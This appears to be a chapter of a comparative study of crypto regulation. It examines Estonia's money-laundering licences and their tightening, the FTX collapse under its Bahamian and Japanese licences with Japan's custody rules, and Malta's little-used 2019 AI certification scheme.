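A 2008 Estonian law covered dealers in "alternative means of payment", and in 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that this included people who traded Bitcoin as a business. In November 2017 a new anti-money-laundering Act replaced that category with two licences, one for exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary money and one for wallets, which hold the keys that control a customer's crypto-assets. This made Estonia the first country to follow the crypto provisions of an EU directive, about six months before the directive was adopted. But the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *A Survey of Service Providers of Virtual Currency* (2020) concedes that the Act also abolished earlier restrictions and made the business "practically uncontrollable". For example, a firm did not have to identify a one-off customer unless the transaction reached €15,000.

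The Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which collects and analyses reports of suspicious transactions, issued the licences and supervised the firms. It was part of the police until 2021, when it became a separate agency under the Ministry of Finance. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about their owners and managers, supplied those people's criminal record certificates, named a suitable compliance officer and paid a €345 fee. They needed no more capital than any other small Estonian company. The FIU could refuse a firm if its papers were incomplete or its managers had convictions, but not merely because it had no office, staff or customers in Estonia.

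In 2014 Estonia began offering e-residency, a state-issued digital identity that lets foreigners set up and run an Estonian company online from abroad. Forkast's *Is Estonia, once a trailblazer in crypto, now killing it off?*, a 2021 article in the crypto press, names the scheme as one reason licences were easy to obtain. By February 2020 about 35% of licensed firms had at least one e-resident among their owners or managers.

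The FIU had 30 working days to decide on an application. In 2018 its supervisory department, which also dealt with pawnbrokers, currency exchanges and other businesses, had four staff. They received 1,182 crypto applications that year, almost 300 each, and refused 58, according to the *Estonia Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2022) by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that had also evaluated Malta. In 2019 the department had nine or ten staff, received 1,519 applications and refused 214. MONEYVAL calculated that the FIU had granted four or five authorisations per working day, and doubted that it could have examined the applications properly.

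### Who held the licences

At the end of 2019 the FIU sent a questionnaire to 855 licensed firms. About half replied, and only 280 of those had started operating. The FIU combined their answers with company records and a closer look at the 43 firms with the largest turnover. Just two of the 43 had both their real business and their owners in Estonia. Estonians made up about 0.15% of all customers. Americans were the largest group, at slightly more than a tenth, followed by Venezuelans, Vietnamese and Russians.

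Many of the firms had only an address in Estonia. One house on the Peterburi road was the registered office of 135 exchange firms, and 57% of exchange firms were registered at 20 addresses. Estonian banks, like Maltese ones, were reluctant to serve the industry, so only a tenth of the firms kept their account in Estonia, while almost 40% had theirs in Lithuania. In its yearbook for 2022, the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2023) describes agents who obtained a licence for a new company, opened a bank account for it and sold the company to foreigners. The FIU suspected that some of the buyers wanted the companies only to move illicit funds.

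Only 16 of the 280 active firms reported any suspicious transaction in 2019, and three firms sent 93% of the reports. The FIU knew of several "exit scams", in which a firm blocks customers' withdrawals and disappears with their assets. It had complaints from victims in places as far apart as Bulgaria and the Marshall Islands.

The survey is good evidence that the firms had weak controls and few ties to Estonia, because the company register confirms much of it, but it is weaker evidence of how much money criminals laundered. By then, Estonian courts had completed only one case of laundering through crypto-assets, involving a little over €50,000. The FIU was also asking for stricter rules and a larger budget, so it had an interest in stressing the danger. But firms that ignored the questionnaire were probably no better run than those that answered it, which suggests the survey understated the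 problem.

### Two tightenings and a shrinking count

Parliament tightened the Act at the end of 2019. From 10 March 2020 firms had to have their headquarters in Estonia, identify every customer whatever the sum, and have a good business reputation. Existing firms had until 1 July to comply. Between March and July the FIU cancelled 1,296 licences belonging to 705 firms. MONEYVAL puts the total for the whole year at 1,784.

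The second reform, which took effect on 15 March 2022, required firms to have share capital of €100,000 or €250,000, depending on their services, as well as an internal auditor and sounder IT systems. CoinGeek's *389 digital asset firms shut down in Estonia amid tough new laws* reports that the application fee also tripled to €10,000. Under the 2020 law, a licence counted as granted if the FIU missed its deadline, a rule that courts had upheld, but since March 2022 a missed deadline has meant refusal.

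The figure of more than 2,000 counts licences, and most firms held two. The FIU issued 2,447 licences to 1,308 firms in 2017–2019. *Estonia Trends and Developments* (Barabash, Nevzorov and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's review of the market, describes a peak of around 2,000 companies, which seems to confuse licences with firms. The table counts firms, using the FIU's figures up to 2023 and MONEYVAL's for 2025.

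| Date | Firms with a licence | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 603 | |
| End of 2019 | 1,234 | up 105% |
| August 2020 | 353 | down 71% |
| End of 2020 | 473 | up 34% |
| End of 2021 | 382 | down 19% |
| End of 2022 | 148 | down 61% |
| 1 May 2023 | 100 | down 32% |
| May 2025 | 39 | down 61% |

The number of firms rose again in the autumn of 2020. Some of the increase may be firms resuming business, since 285 had suspended theirs that summer. But the FIU was also granting new licences under the stricter rules, and it later regretted granting two of them.

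Published figures for early 2022 differ. The FIU counted 381 valid authorisations at the end of 2021, which nearly matches the 382 firms in its yearbook. *Estonia’s Licensed Crypto Firms Drop 80% under New Regulatory Regime* (Oladipupo, 2023) gives 489 for 15 March 2022. That figure appears to be the sum of two numbers in an FIU statement, which *Estonia Tightens Authorization of Virtual Asset Services* (Fintechnews Baltic, 2023) reproduces. The FIU announced that 389 authorisations had ended since 15 March 2022 and that 100 remained.

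The sector is very unlikely to have grown by more than 100 firms in ten weeks. The FIU granted only one crypto licence in the second half of 2021, and MONEYVAL counted 369 in May 2022, close to the December figure. The count of 389 probably includes leftover licences of the two older types, which the FIU also cancelled in 2022, so some firms appear twice. If so, the number of firms had fallen by about 74% by May 2023, not 80%.

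Firms gave up nearly 200 of the 389 authorisations, and the FIU revoked almost as many. For 2020 and 2021, MONEYVAL lists only revocations, mostly of firms that were inactive or had no link with Estonia. Surrenders and revocations are not clearly distinct, because some firms gave up a licence when they saw they were about to lose it.

Many others never tried to meet the new requirements. The law firm Sorainen, which handled several renewals, reports that the FIU had received only 135 renewal applications by the June 2022 deadline, from a sector of about 370 firms. Some applications named board members who did not know they had been appointed. Others contained falsified CVs, or business plans identical to those of other firms.

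Barabash and colleagues (2026) give the figure of "about 50", but MONEYVAL's *Estonia 2nd Enhanced Follow-up Report & Technical Compliance Re-Rating* (2025) had already counted 39. The FIU stopped issuing crypto licences at the end of 2024, so the number is unlikely to have risen since. The number of licences fell 97% from its peak at the end of 2019 to May 2025.

### Garantex and Izibits

Garantex was among the largest firms licensed by the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU). It held its licence from 27 November 2020, eight months after the first tightening of the licensing rules, to 24 February 2022. It handled more than €5 billion a year, much of it connected with Russia. Inspectors arrived in December 2021. The FIU's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services* (2022) reports that the firm had failed to verify the identity of over 90% of its customers as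 required, and that funds linked to crime had passed through it.

Garantex surrendered its licence before the FIU could revoke it, and the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. Giving up the licence ended Estonia's association with the exchange but did little to stop it. Garantex kept operating from Russia until American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers in March 2025.

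The Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) cancelled the licence of a smaller firm, Izibits, on 8 November 2021, the same day the United States sanctioned the firm. American officials tied Izibits to Chatex, a crypto platform that had handled the proceeds of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FIU (2021) added that Izibits had ignored its enquiries and had provided services when it had no right to. Some of the damage may therefore have come from activity outside the licence. Even so, the FIU acknowledged that the 2020 reform had not been enough to deal with the growing risks.

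Some firms responded to the FIU's scrutiny by moving abroad. Hodltech, another of the largest firms, had one employee in Estonia and three people worldwide managing risk. It gave up its licence on 15 June 2022 and told the FIU that it would move to a neighbouring country with lower standards. The FIU then had to drop a penalty case because the company had dissolved itself through a merger.

### Zondacrypto and the limits of supervision

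Zondacrypto was a crypto exchange with many Polish customers. Its operator, BB Trade Estonia, obtained its licence on 5 October 2020, thirteen days after the FIU completed its survey. The company kept the licence through the 2022 reform, which removed nine in ten of its competitors. Sorainen advised on the renewal.

On 18 May 2026 the FIU barred the company from accepting new customers or further deposits and ordered it to comply with the conditions of its licence. The company did not respond, and the FIU revoked the licence on 29 June, two days before all remaining licences of the old type lapsed. An Estonian court declared the company bankrupt in August, according to *Подозреваемая в крупном мошенничестве криптофирма обанкротилась в Эстонии* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language Estonian business paper. Polish authorities have opened a criminal investigation into a suspected fraud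 of more than €80 million, and Estonian prosecutors are looking into possible money laundering. *Жертвы скандальной криптоплатформы потеряли от 13 евро до 1,2 млн* (2026), also in Деловые ведомости, reports that by mid-September 1,129 people had claimed about €23.5 million from the bankruptcy administrator.

Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) followed the legal procedure, which requires it to set a deadline before revoking a licence for non-compliance. But this did little to help customers whose money was already in the exchange. According to the FIU's announcement, *The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence* (2026), the agency mainly checks whether a firm's documents meet the legal requirements. It had no mandate to check whether customers' assets were safe, or existed at all.

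This gap was publicly known. In 2020 the FIU had proposed bringing crypto firms under financial supervision, and in its yearbook for 2022 it warned people to be careful about whom they trusted with their money. MiCA, the EU regime that also replaced Malta's licence, closes the gap by requiring firms to safeguard customers' assets. Estonia's financial regulator, Finantsinspektsioon, took over licensing in January 2025, but existing firms could stay with the FIU until July 2026.

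Few of them made the change. Finantsinspektsioon received five applications for crypto licences in 2025. According to Деловые ведомости's *Новые правила поджимают* (2026), one Estonian firm held the new licence on 1 July 2026 and about ten were waiting for a decision. In March 2026, 67 firms licensed in other EU countries were serving Estonia, so Estonian customers now depend mostly on foreign supervisors.

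### An empty licence, or a state correcting itself

MONEYVAL welcomed the cancellations but concluded that "these firms should never have been licensed in the first place". The FIU had cancelled licences because compliance officers were unsuitable or firms had submitted false information, faults that the licensing process exists to catch. The Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2022) reminded the firms that the national risk assessment had listed weak requirements for applicants and poor supervision among the main risks. Officials had examined little more than the paperwork for most licence holders before 2020, though a customer in Venezuela might have taken the licence as a sign that an EU government had examined the exchange.

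The main evidence for self-correction is the timing of the reforms. The FIU warned of the risks in its 2018 yearbook, and Parliament tightened the law about a year later, before the worst cases became public. It prepared the second reform in the autumn of 2021, while Bitcoin was climbing to a record price. A government that cared mostly about publicity would have had good reason to wait, since Estonia had more crypto licences than any other country. The FIU's new director, Matis Mäeker, told the press that he wanted to cancel all the licences and start again, because the firms moved huge sums and Estonia gained nothing from it.

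Estonia also had an outside reason to act. The second reform took effect six weeks before MONEYVAL's evaluators arrived, and Bloomberg Law's *Estonia Passes Key Money-Laundering Test After Crypto Crackdown* (2023) reports that officials had feared the grey list. They had also been through the Danske Bank scandal, in which some €200 billion of largely suspicious money flowed through the bank's Estonian branch. Coercion therefore contributed to the correction alongside learning, though the FIU's first warnings came well before the evaluation.

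The licence meant little from 2017 to 2019, but later reforms made it a real check on money laundering. They did not make it a guarantee of customers' money, as Zondacrypto's customers discovered. The evidence that hype shaped the original law is thinner than in Malta. Estonian officials showed some interest in crypto, and in 2017 the head of the e-residency programme proposed a national token, but the licence itself came out of an anti-money-laundering reform. The excitement was mostly among the applicants. The law gave the FIU no grounds to refuse firms that it knew it could not supervise, so it kept admitting them.

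## One exchange under two licences: FTX in the Bahamas and Japan

The crypto exchange FTX held licences in the Bahamas and Japan when it collapsed in November 2022. After 101 days, customers of its Japanese subsidiary could withdraw everything they held there, while most other customers waited more than two years for a first payment. Zondacrypto's Estonian licence came with no check that customers' assets existed, and FTX's two licences differed in their checks on customers' assets.

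Sam Bankman-Fried, an American trader, founded FTX in 2019. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm, and FTX secretly let Alameda spend FTX customers' deposits. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### The Bahamian law of 2020

The Bahamas, a country of about 400,000 people, began drafting its crypto law during a slump in the market. Its Securities Commission consulted on a first draft in April and May 2019, then published a revised draft on 14 October 2020 and gave the public one week to comment. The Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act (DARE Act) took effect on 14 December 2020, the week Bitcoin first passed $20,000.

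In his *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*, Attorney General Ryan Pinder (2022) said the government wanted the law both to take advantage of a new industry and to protect the existing financial sector from the risks of unregulated crypto, such as illicit finance. The finance minister had stressed the first reason in 2020. According to PAM Insight, he told Parliament that the bill should expand the regulated financial sector and create openings for entrepreneurs. The Commission's staff explained the new duties to firms under the slogan "DARE to Innovate".

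The October draft of the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Bill, 2020* (2020) required the Commission to supervise crypto firms and also to promote "conditions that facilitate innovation and development" of their business. Malta's regulator also had to weigh innovation, but it had a duty to refuse anyone who might endanger investors.

The main revisions to the draft concerned money laundering. They gave crypto firms the same duties to identify customers as other financial institutions, in line with the standards of the FATF, which had grey-listed Malta. The draft also had sections on firms' finances, record-keeping, and an exchange's systems and controls, but none devoted to the custody of customers' assets. Outside pressure had therefore improved the law on money laundering, but not on custody, the problem that harmed FTX's customers.

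FTX had been running its business from Hong Kong. It incorporated a Bahamian company, FTX Digital Markets, on 22 July 2021, and the Commission approved its licence that September. The prime minister called FTX's arrival "proof that we are headed in the right direction", as CoinGeek later recalled. FTX bought property, hired and trained Bahamians, and sponsored local charities. Estonia had admitted firms in bulk, whereas the Commission's register listed only five in November 2022, but these included FTX, one of the largest exchanges in the world.

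### What the Commission could see

FTX consisted of more than 100 companies in dozens of jurisdictions. According to Pinder, the Bahamas regulated only one of them, FTX Digital Markets. The Commission did not supervise Alameda or FTX Trading, the group's main company, which was incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda.

The October draft shows how this could happen. A firm did business "in" the Bahamas if it served Bahamian residents, and "from within" the country if it was a Bahamian company serving anyone. Under that wording, an Antiguan company could have its managers in Nassau and serve foreigners without needing to register. The Commission could inspect the firms it did register, but the customers' money had moved between companies.

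The Commission's *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) lists two directors for FTX Digital Markets, Bankman-Fried and Ryan Salame, both senior figures in the group. It shows the posts of compliance officer and money-laundering reporting officer as vacant, while the other four firms on the register had filled theirs. The entry dates from 12 November 2022, two days after the Commission suspended the company, so the people who held those posts may only just have resigned.

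Taking customers' assets was unacceptable in the Bahamas, as it was in Japan. The Block's *Bahamas securities regulator freezes FTX assets* reports that, when word spread that FTX had sent customers' assets to Alameda, the Commission said any such transfer would have been made without clients' consent and was "potentially unlawful". But the Commission had no routine way to detect such transfers. It learned of them on 9 November 2022, when Salame told it that customers' assets had gone to cover Alameda's losses.

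Comparing customers' balances with the coins in FTX's wallets would probably have exposed the problem much earlier. The Conversation reports that FTX later acknowledged it had held only 0.1% of the bitcoin and 1.2% of the ether (the second-largest crypto-asset) that customers believed it held. Customers had withdrawn some coins in the final rush, but a solvent exchange would still have had enough for those who remained.

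### The week of the collapse

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later Binance announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Binance reached a non-binding agreement to buy FTX on 8 November and abandoned it the next day.

On 10 November the Commission froze the Bahamian company's assets, suspended its registration and asked the Supreme Court to appoint a provisional liquidator, an official who takes control of a company while the court decides whether to close it. FTX Trading and most of the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States the next day. On 12 November the Commission obtained a court order to move the Bahamian company's digital assets into wallets that only the Commission controlled. In its *Securities Commission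 Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022), the Commission justified the move by citing the danger of hacking, and pointed out that FTX's new managers were themselves reporting large thefts.

Those managers, who ran the American bankruptcy, accused the Commission of interfering with their case. The Commission valued the assets it had taken at more than $3.5 billion when it moved them, but the managers valued them at $426 million, since a large part was FTT that nobody would buy at the old price.

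FTX had meanwhile let some Bahamian customers withdraw ahead of everyone else and claimed that local regulators required it. The Commission denied requiring it and warned in *Securities Commission Addresses FTX Statement on Bahamian Withdrawals* (2022) that a liquidator might be able to recover such payments.

Japan probably acted before the Bahamas, although Pinder praised the Commission as the first regulator in the world to take significant steps and claimed that no other country could have moved so quickly. Japan suspended FTX's subsidiary late on the same date that the Commission acted, and midnight in Tokyo was ten in the morning in Nassau. The Commission acted fast once it knew of the problem, and its powers to freeze assets and go to court worked as the law intended, but by then much less was left to protect.

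### The 2024 replacement

In an address less than three weeks after the collapse, Pinder continued to invite crypto firms to the country. He compared the turmoil with the dotcom crash and predicted that it would pass. The Commission proposed a replacement for the 2020 Act in April 2023, and the Government of The Bahamas' *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024* (2024) repealed the earlier law.

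The new Act kept the requirement for an exchange to have adequate systems and controls, and added a section on exchanges that hold customers' assets. Another new section covers staking, in which holders lock up crypto-assets to help run a blockchain and earn a return. The Act also covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady price. FTX was not the only reason for these changes, since the Bahamas had planned amendments before the collapse, according to the legal guide Chambers. But the separate section on custody addresses the cause of the losses much more directly than the 2020 draft did.

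### Mt. Gox and Coincheck

Japan had already had two cases of customers losing their assets. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was once the world's largest, failed in 2014 after losing bitcoin then worth about ¥48 billion (some $480 million). Its creditors only began to receive bitcoin back in July 2024.

Japan's first crypto law, passed in 2016 and in force from April 2017, required exchanges to register, hold minimum capital, run secure systems, identify customers and keep customers' assets separate from their own. *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan* (Amaya, 2022), a presentation by a vice minister at the country's Financial Services Agency (FSA), traces the law to Mt. Gox and to a G7 declaration and new FATF guidance in June 2015. The law was therefore partly a response to outside pressure.

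The law did not prevent the next loss. In January 2018 thieves stole about $530 million of the crypto-asset NEM from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, which kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet. Coincheck had applied to register but was still operating under the law's transition provisions, an arrangement that also left customers exposed in Malta. The rules already required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, but did not limit how much they could keep online.

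An FSA study group met eleven times between April and December 2018 to discuss changes to the rules. Parliament adopted the amendments in May 2019, and they took effect on 1 May 2020 (Morrison & Foerster, *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update*, 2020). The tighter rules were costly for the industry, and many exchanges struggled to meet them, according to The Japan Times (2023). Coincheck registered in 2019, after the financial group Monex bought it for about $33 million.

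### How Japan separates customers' assets

Japan treats customers' money and their coins differently. The *Payment Services Act* (2009), to which Parliament later added the crypto rules, requires an exchange to place customers' money with a trust company or similar institution, with the customers as beneficiaries of the trust. The *Cabinet Office Order on Cryptoasset Exchange Service Providers* (2017), as amended, sets out the details.

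Every business day, the exchange must calculate what it owes each customer. If the trust holds too little, the exchange has two business days to make up the difference. The exchange must also appoint a lawyer, accountant or similar professional as the customers' agent. If the exchange goes bankrupt or a regulator suspends it, the agent takes over the customers' rights, and the exchange then needs the agent's permission to tell the trustee how to invest the money.

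The exchange must keep customers' coins separate from its own and be able to identify each customer's share immediately. It must store at least 95% of customers' coins, by yen value, in cold wallets (devices that are always disconnected from the internet) or with equivalent security. It may keep up to 5% online, but only as much as it needs to serve customers smoothly. For each customer coin it keeps online, it must hold one of its own of the same kind in a cold wallet.

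For example, an exchange that holds 100 bitcoin for customers must keep at least 95 offline. If it keeps the other five online, it must also keep five of its own bitcoin offline. If a thief emptied the online wallet, the exchange would still have the 100 bitcoin it owes customers.

An outside accountant must audit these arrangements at least once a year. The exchange must also regularly report its customer holdings to the FSA, with supporting documents, and officials may inspect its premises and books. If the firm fails, customers have priority over its general creditors, according to the financial writer J.P. Koning's *Six reasons why FTX Japan survived while the rest of FTX burned* (Moneyness, 2022). A dishonest exchange could still steal by falsifying its daily calculation between audits, but it would have to deceive a trustee and an auditor as well as its customers.

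### Getting the money out

Japan's finance minister explained the suspension of FTX Japan the next morning. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2022), his main reason was to prevent customers' assets from flowing out to affiliated companies. FTX Japan had also stopped withdrawals without clearly explaining why.

The authorities also ordered FTX Japan to keep its assets in the country. They could do this under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act because the firm was registered to deal in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, as well as crypto. The Payment Services Act, the main crypto law, gave them no such power until Parliament amended it in 2025. Japan's defence against the group's collapse therefore depended partly on a second registration that an ordinary crypto exchange might not have had.

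FTX Japan was also part of the American bankruptcy filing, which normally freezes a company's assets while the court decides who gets them. The firm argued that its customers' assets did not belong in those proceedings because of how it held them and who owned them under Japanese law. FTX's new managers approved its plan to reopen. Withdrawals resumed at noon on 21 February 2023, and customers could take out their full balances, according to FTX Japan (2023). Customers could withdraw crypto directly, but had to convert US dollars into yen first. Bloomberg (2023) called FTX Japan the first FTX unit to let customers withdraw again.

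The table compares this with the repayments from the American bankruptcy. Bitcoinist's *Fourth Payout* (2026) gives the dates and sizes of the first four repayments, and the crypto news site Unchained covers the fifth.

| Date | Who could collect | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Customers of FTX Japan | Full balances, in cash and coins |
| February 2025 | Creditors with claims under $50,000 | About $1.2 billion in total |
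| May 2025 | Larger creditors | 54% to 72% of their claims |
| September 2025 | Eligible creditors | About $1.6 billion in total |
| March 2026 | Eligible creditors | About $2.2 billion; cumulative total of 96% for FTX.com customers and 100% for American ones |
| July 2026 | Eligible creditors | About $900 million; cumulative total of 105% for both groups, and 120% for small claims |

Customers of FTX.com, the international exchange, could choose to claim through the Bahamian company instead. FTX Digital Markets' *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Joint Official Liquidators* (2024) describes the separate claims process that the company's liquidators ran.

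For a customer who held bitcoin, the 105% repayment was worth less than the one in Japan, because it was a percentage of the customer's claim in dollars. The bankruptcy valued crypto-assets at their prices in November 2022, near the bottom of the market, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX.com and no other assets there would have received around $20,000 in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. A customer of FTX Japan could have withdrawn the bitcoin itself two years earlier and kept it.

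The money for the American repayments came from selling assets that FTX and Alameda had bought, including shares in the AI developer Anthropic worth about $900 million, according to The Conversation. FTX's customers recovered their dollars partly because an investment made by the people who had misused their deposits happened to rise in value. If it had fallen, the Bahamian licence would not have made up the difference.

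### Was it the rules or the subsidiary?

FTX Japan was small, with net assets of about ¥10 billion ($74 million) in September 2022, according to Bloomberg. By its own account, it held about ¥6 billion of customers' money in trust and 3,194 bitcoin in cold wallets. Alameda's shortfall was billions of dollars, so Bankman-Fried had little to gain from raiding the Japanese business. The fact that its assets survived does not prove that he would have taken them under weaker rules.

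FTX Japan had also been a regulated Japanese exchange, Liquid, before FTX bought it in early 2022 and renamed it. Its staff, trust arrangements and cold wallets may owe more to Liquid's years under Japanese supervision than to anything the FSA did about FTX. That would still be an effect of Japanese rules, but it would make FTX Japan a poor guide to how those rules work on a firm that tries to evade them from the start.

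FTX had entered Australia in a similar way, by taking over a firm with a financial licence, and its business there was also small. Yet Moneyness reports that the Australian customers had to compete with FTX Trading, the parent company, for part of what was left. Customers of FTX US, which never obtained New York's crypto licence, were stuck as well. Evidently, neither a subsidiary's small size nor the purchase of a licensed firm was enough to protect customers. However, the Australian licence was a general financial one, not written for exchanges that hold crypto-assets.

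Some Japanese residents had opened accounts on FTX.com, and FTX moved some of these to its Japanese subsidiary after the purchase. FTX Japan told customers that only verified accounts with itself or Liquid's Japanese arm qualified for withdrawal, which excluded assets on FTX.com. Two people in Tokyo who had both signed up with FTX.com could therefore fare very differently, depending on which company held their assets in November 2022. This is strong evidence that the legal arrangements mattered, even if Liquid's staff deserve some credit for carrying them out.

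The FSA claims much of that credit. Amaya (2023), in *The crypto-asset world is sobering up*, attributes the protection of FTX Japan's customers to separation and outside audits. As a senior official, Amaya has an interest in that explanation, but the reopened withdrawals and the firm's later history support it. The Japanese exchange bitFlyer bought FTX Japan in July 2024 with the American bankruptcy court's approval, and the company, renamed Custodiem, was still offering withdrawals of full balances in March 2026 (Custodiem, 2026).

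### Rules written after a loss

Enthusiasm alone cannot explain the contrast, because Japan wanted a crypto industry too. According to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, in early 2022 the government set up a team to promote Web3, a proposed blockchain-based internet, and adopted it as a national strategy. Ruling-party lawmakers kept pushing for it after FTX collapsed. But Japan's custody rules were already in force, and the government could promote Web3 without removing them. The Bahamas was trying to attract the industry while writing its first rules for it.

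Japan's losses shaped what its law covers. The Mt. Gox loss led to the requirement to separate customers' assets, and the Coincheck loss led to the limit on online storage. Officials could see how the money had disappeared and wrote rules against it. The Bahamas followed the same pattern when its 2024 Act added a section on custody. A government can also point to past losses when firms complain about cost, as Japan needed to when exchanges struggled with the 2020 rules.

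Yet a loss does not guarantee a good rule. The law that followed Mt. Gox still left Coincheck's customers exposed, and Japan had to tighten its rules. A government can also learn from another country's losses. Mt. Gox and Coincheck were famous well before the Bahamas finished its draft, and it could have copied Japan's tighter rules, which took effect seven months before the DARE Act. In Shipan and Volden's terms, the Bahamas had the opportunity to learn but was mainly competing for firms and meeting the FATF's demands. Countries that neglected custody faced no threat comparable to the grey list.

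The regulators also differed in size and reach. Japan's FSA already supervised banks, insurers and securities firms, and needed only to protect the local customers of a local company. FTX's global group had its headquarters in the Bahamas, but the Bahamian Commission had authority over only one part of it. Even if the Bahamas had adopted Japan's rules, they might not have saved FTX.com's customers unless the Commission had also required the company it supervised to hold the assets.

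## Malta's AI certificate of 2019

On 3 October 2019, as most of the firms interested in a Maltese crypto licence were dropping out, the government announced a certificate for AI systems, which it called the world's first national programme of its kind. Silvio Schembri, the junior minister for the digital economy, presented it at a technology conference alongside a national AI strategy. According to the Government of Malta's *Launch of Malta’s National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme* (2019), he said Malta had won global recognition as "The Blockchain Island" and it was now time "to put Malta on the map" in AI. He wanted the country's AI programme to rank among the ten with the highest impact.

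The certificate was still a draft when it was announced. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), which Parliament had created in 2018 to certify blockchain software, published the guidelines the same day and invited comments until 1 November. Schembri cited no accident or new research that made a certificate necessary, and he stressed that it would give applicants "valuable recognition in the marketplace". These are signs of promotional regulation, but the papers behind the certificate discussed biased results, unexplained decisions and attacks on AI systems at some length, so publicity was probably not its only purpose.

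The strategy also brought Malta publicity. The MDIA advertised the strategy's place in an index by Tortoise Media in *Malta’s National AI Strategy ranked 10th best amongst 54 countries*. Schembri had planned to carry out more than 70 actions by the end of 2022. In its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the MDIA counted 33 of the 72 actions as established.

### From application to certificate

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) added AI to the voluntary scheme it already ran for blockchain. Its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) defined AI broadly, including both neural networks and decades-old statistical methods for sorting data into groups. An owner who wanted the certificate had to explain why, pay the first instalment of a fee and submit a business model. The MDIA checked that the owner and the main shareholders were "fit and proper", the same test that crypto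 firms faced.

The owner also had to submit a blueprint, a technical document describing the system's purpose and limits, its algorithms and training data, how the owner had tested its results, and how it would respond to unexpected inputs. If the MDIA was satisfied, it sent a letter of intent, which could list problems for the owner to fix.

The owner then hired a systems auditor, a private firm registered with the MDIA. Lovin Malta named KPMG, PwC, BDO and STIS as the first four. The MDIA had to confirm that the auditor was competent to judge the particular system, and the auditor then had three months to report.

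Auditors worked from control objectives, which are goals that an owner's safeguards must meet. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) based its existing objectives on security, processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly), availability, confidentiality and the protection of personal data. It planned to add others for AI. An owner who passed would receive a two-year certificate, with an audit every year. The owner also had to appoint a technical administrator who could intervene if the system broke the law or caused users a material loss. The MDIA could relax this requirement where the technology made it impractical, as long as the owner told users.

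An AI system also had to comply with Malta's ethics framework, *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* (Malta.AI Taskforce, 2019). Wayne Grixti, then the MDIA's chief technology officer, chaired the task force that wrote it. The framework's four principles were human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand and challenge what a system does. The task force aligned them with an EU expert group's April 2019 guidelines.

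The framework turned these principles into practices, such as building a stop button, preparing a fallback plan and estimating the damage that wrong results could cause. To guard against attacks, it suggested that developers consider withholding research or not deploying a system. The task force acknowledged that the principles were ambiguous and asked, for example, how to define and measure fairness. It recommended that developers consider several definitions and then adopt a "working definition". An auditor can check whether a stop button works, but a check on fairness means much less if the owner, who also wrote the blueprint and hired the auditor, has chosen the definition.

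The guidelines still reflected the scheme's origin in blockchain. They listed money laundering and terrorist financing first among the laws that an AI owner had to address. They also said that if the English description of a system conflicted with its code, the English would prevail. That rule suits a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a blockchain, but is less useful for a neural network, which learns most of its behaviour from data.

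### How many systems the MDIA certified

The MDIA does not appear to have published the number of AI systems it certified. It was supposed to enter each one in a public register, but its annual reports for 2022 and 2025 give no count. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, also gives no figure, but it records that the programme began in 2019, was non-binding and is now "Inactive – initiative complete". Since the entry describes the programme as a set of guidance notes, "complete" may mean only that the MDIA published them.

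The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) probably certified very few AI systems and may have certified none. In 2022 it said it was developing a new framework to widen its certification "beyond certification for DLT solutions", where DLT is distributed ledger technology, which includes blockchain. That would be an odd thing to say if it had already been certifying AI. The MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 describes its work on AI since 2019 and mentions the ethics framework but not the certificate.

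The accounts also suggest little demand. The MDIA earned €108,500 from its own operations in 2021 and €20,000 in 2022, when the government gave it a subsidy of €2.4 million. These figures do not separate certification fees from other income, so they don't show how many certificates it issued. But they fit poorly with what Kenneth Brincat said soon after he became the MDIA's chief executive. In an interview with Camilleri Clarke, *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, he said that more and more businesses were requesting certification.

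Grixti was more candid in written answers to Parliament before he became the MDIA's chair in September 2022. He called the requirements for certifying blockchain systems rather onerous for a voluntary scheme and admitted that some efforts had not produced the desired results, according to the Parliament of Malta's *Nomina tas-Sur Wayne Grixti*. He also said that Malta had had no foreign model to follow. The AI certificate used much the same procedure as the blockchain certification.

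The MDIA had hoped that other regulators would create demand for certification. It recommended that each industry's regulator decide whether to make certification compulsory, as MaltaCEOs.mt's *How MDIA’s certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* explains. Crypto firms needed a systems audit for their licence, as The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019) points out. AI owners had no such duty, and a new Maltese certificate was unlikely to impress foreign customers who had never heard of it.

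The lack of any obligation to hold the certificate explains the programme's end better than fading enthusiasm does. AI attracted far more attention after ChatGPT than it had in 2019, but the MDIA went on replacing its old certification scheme.

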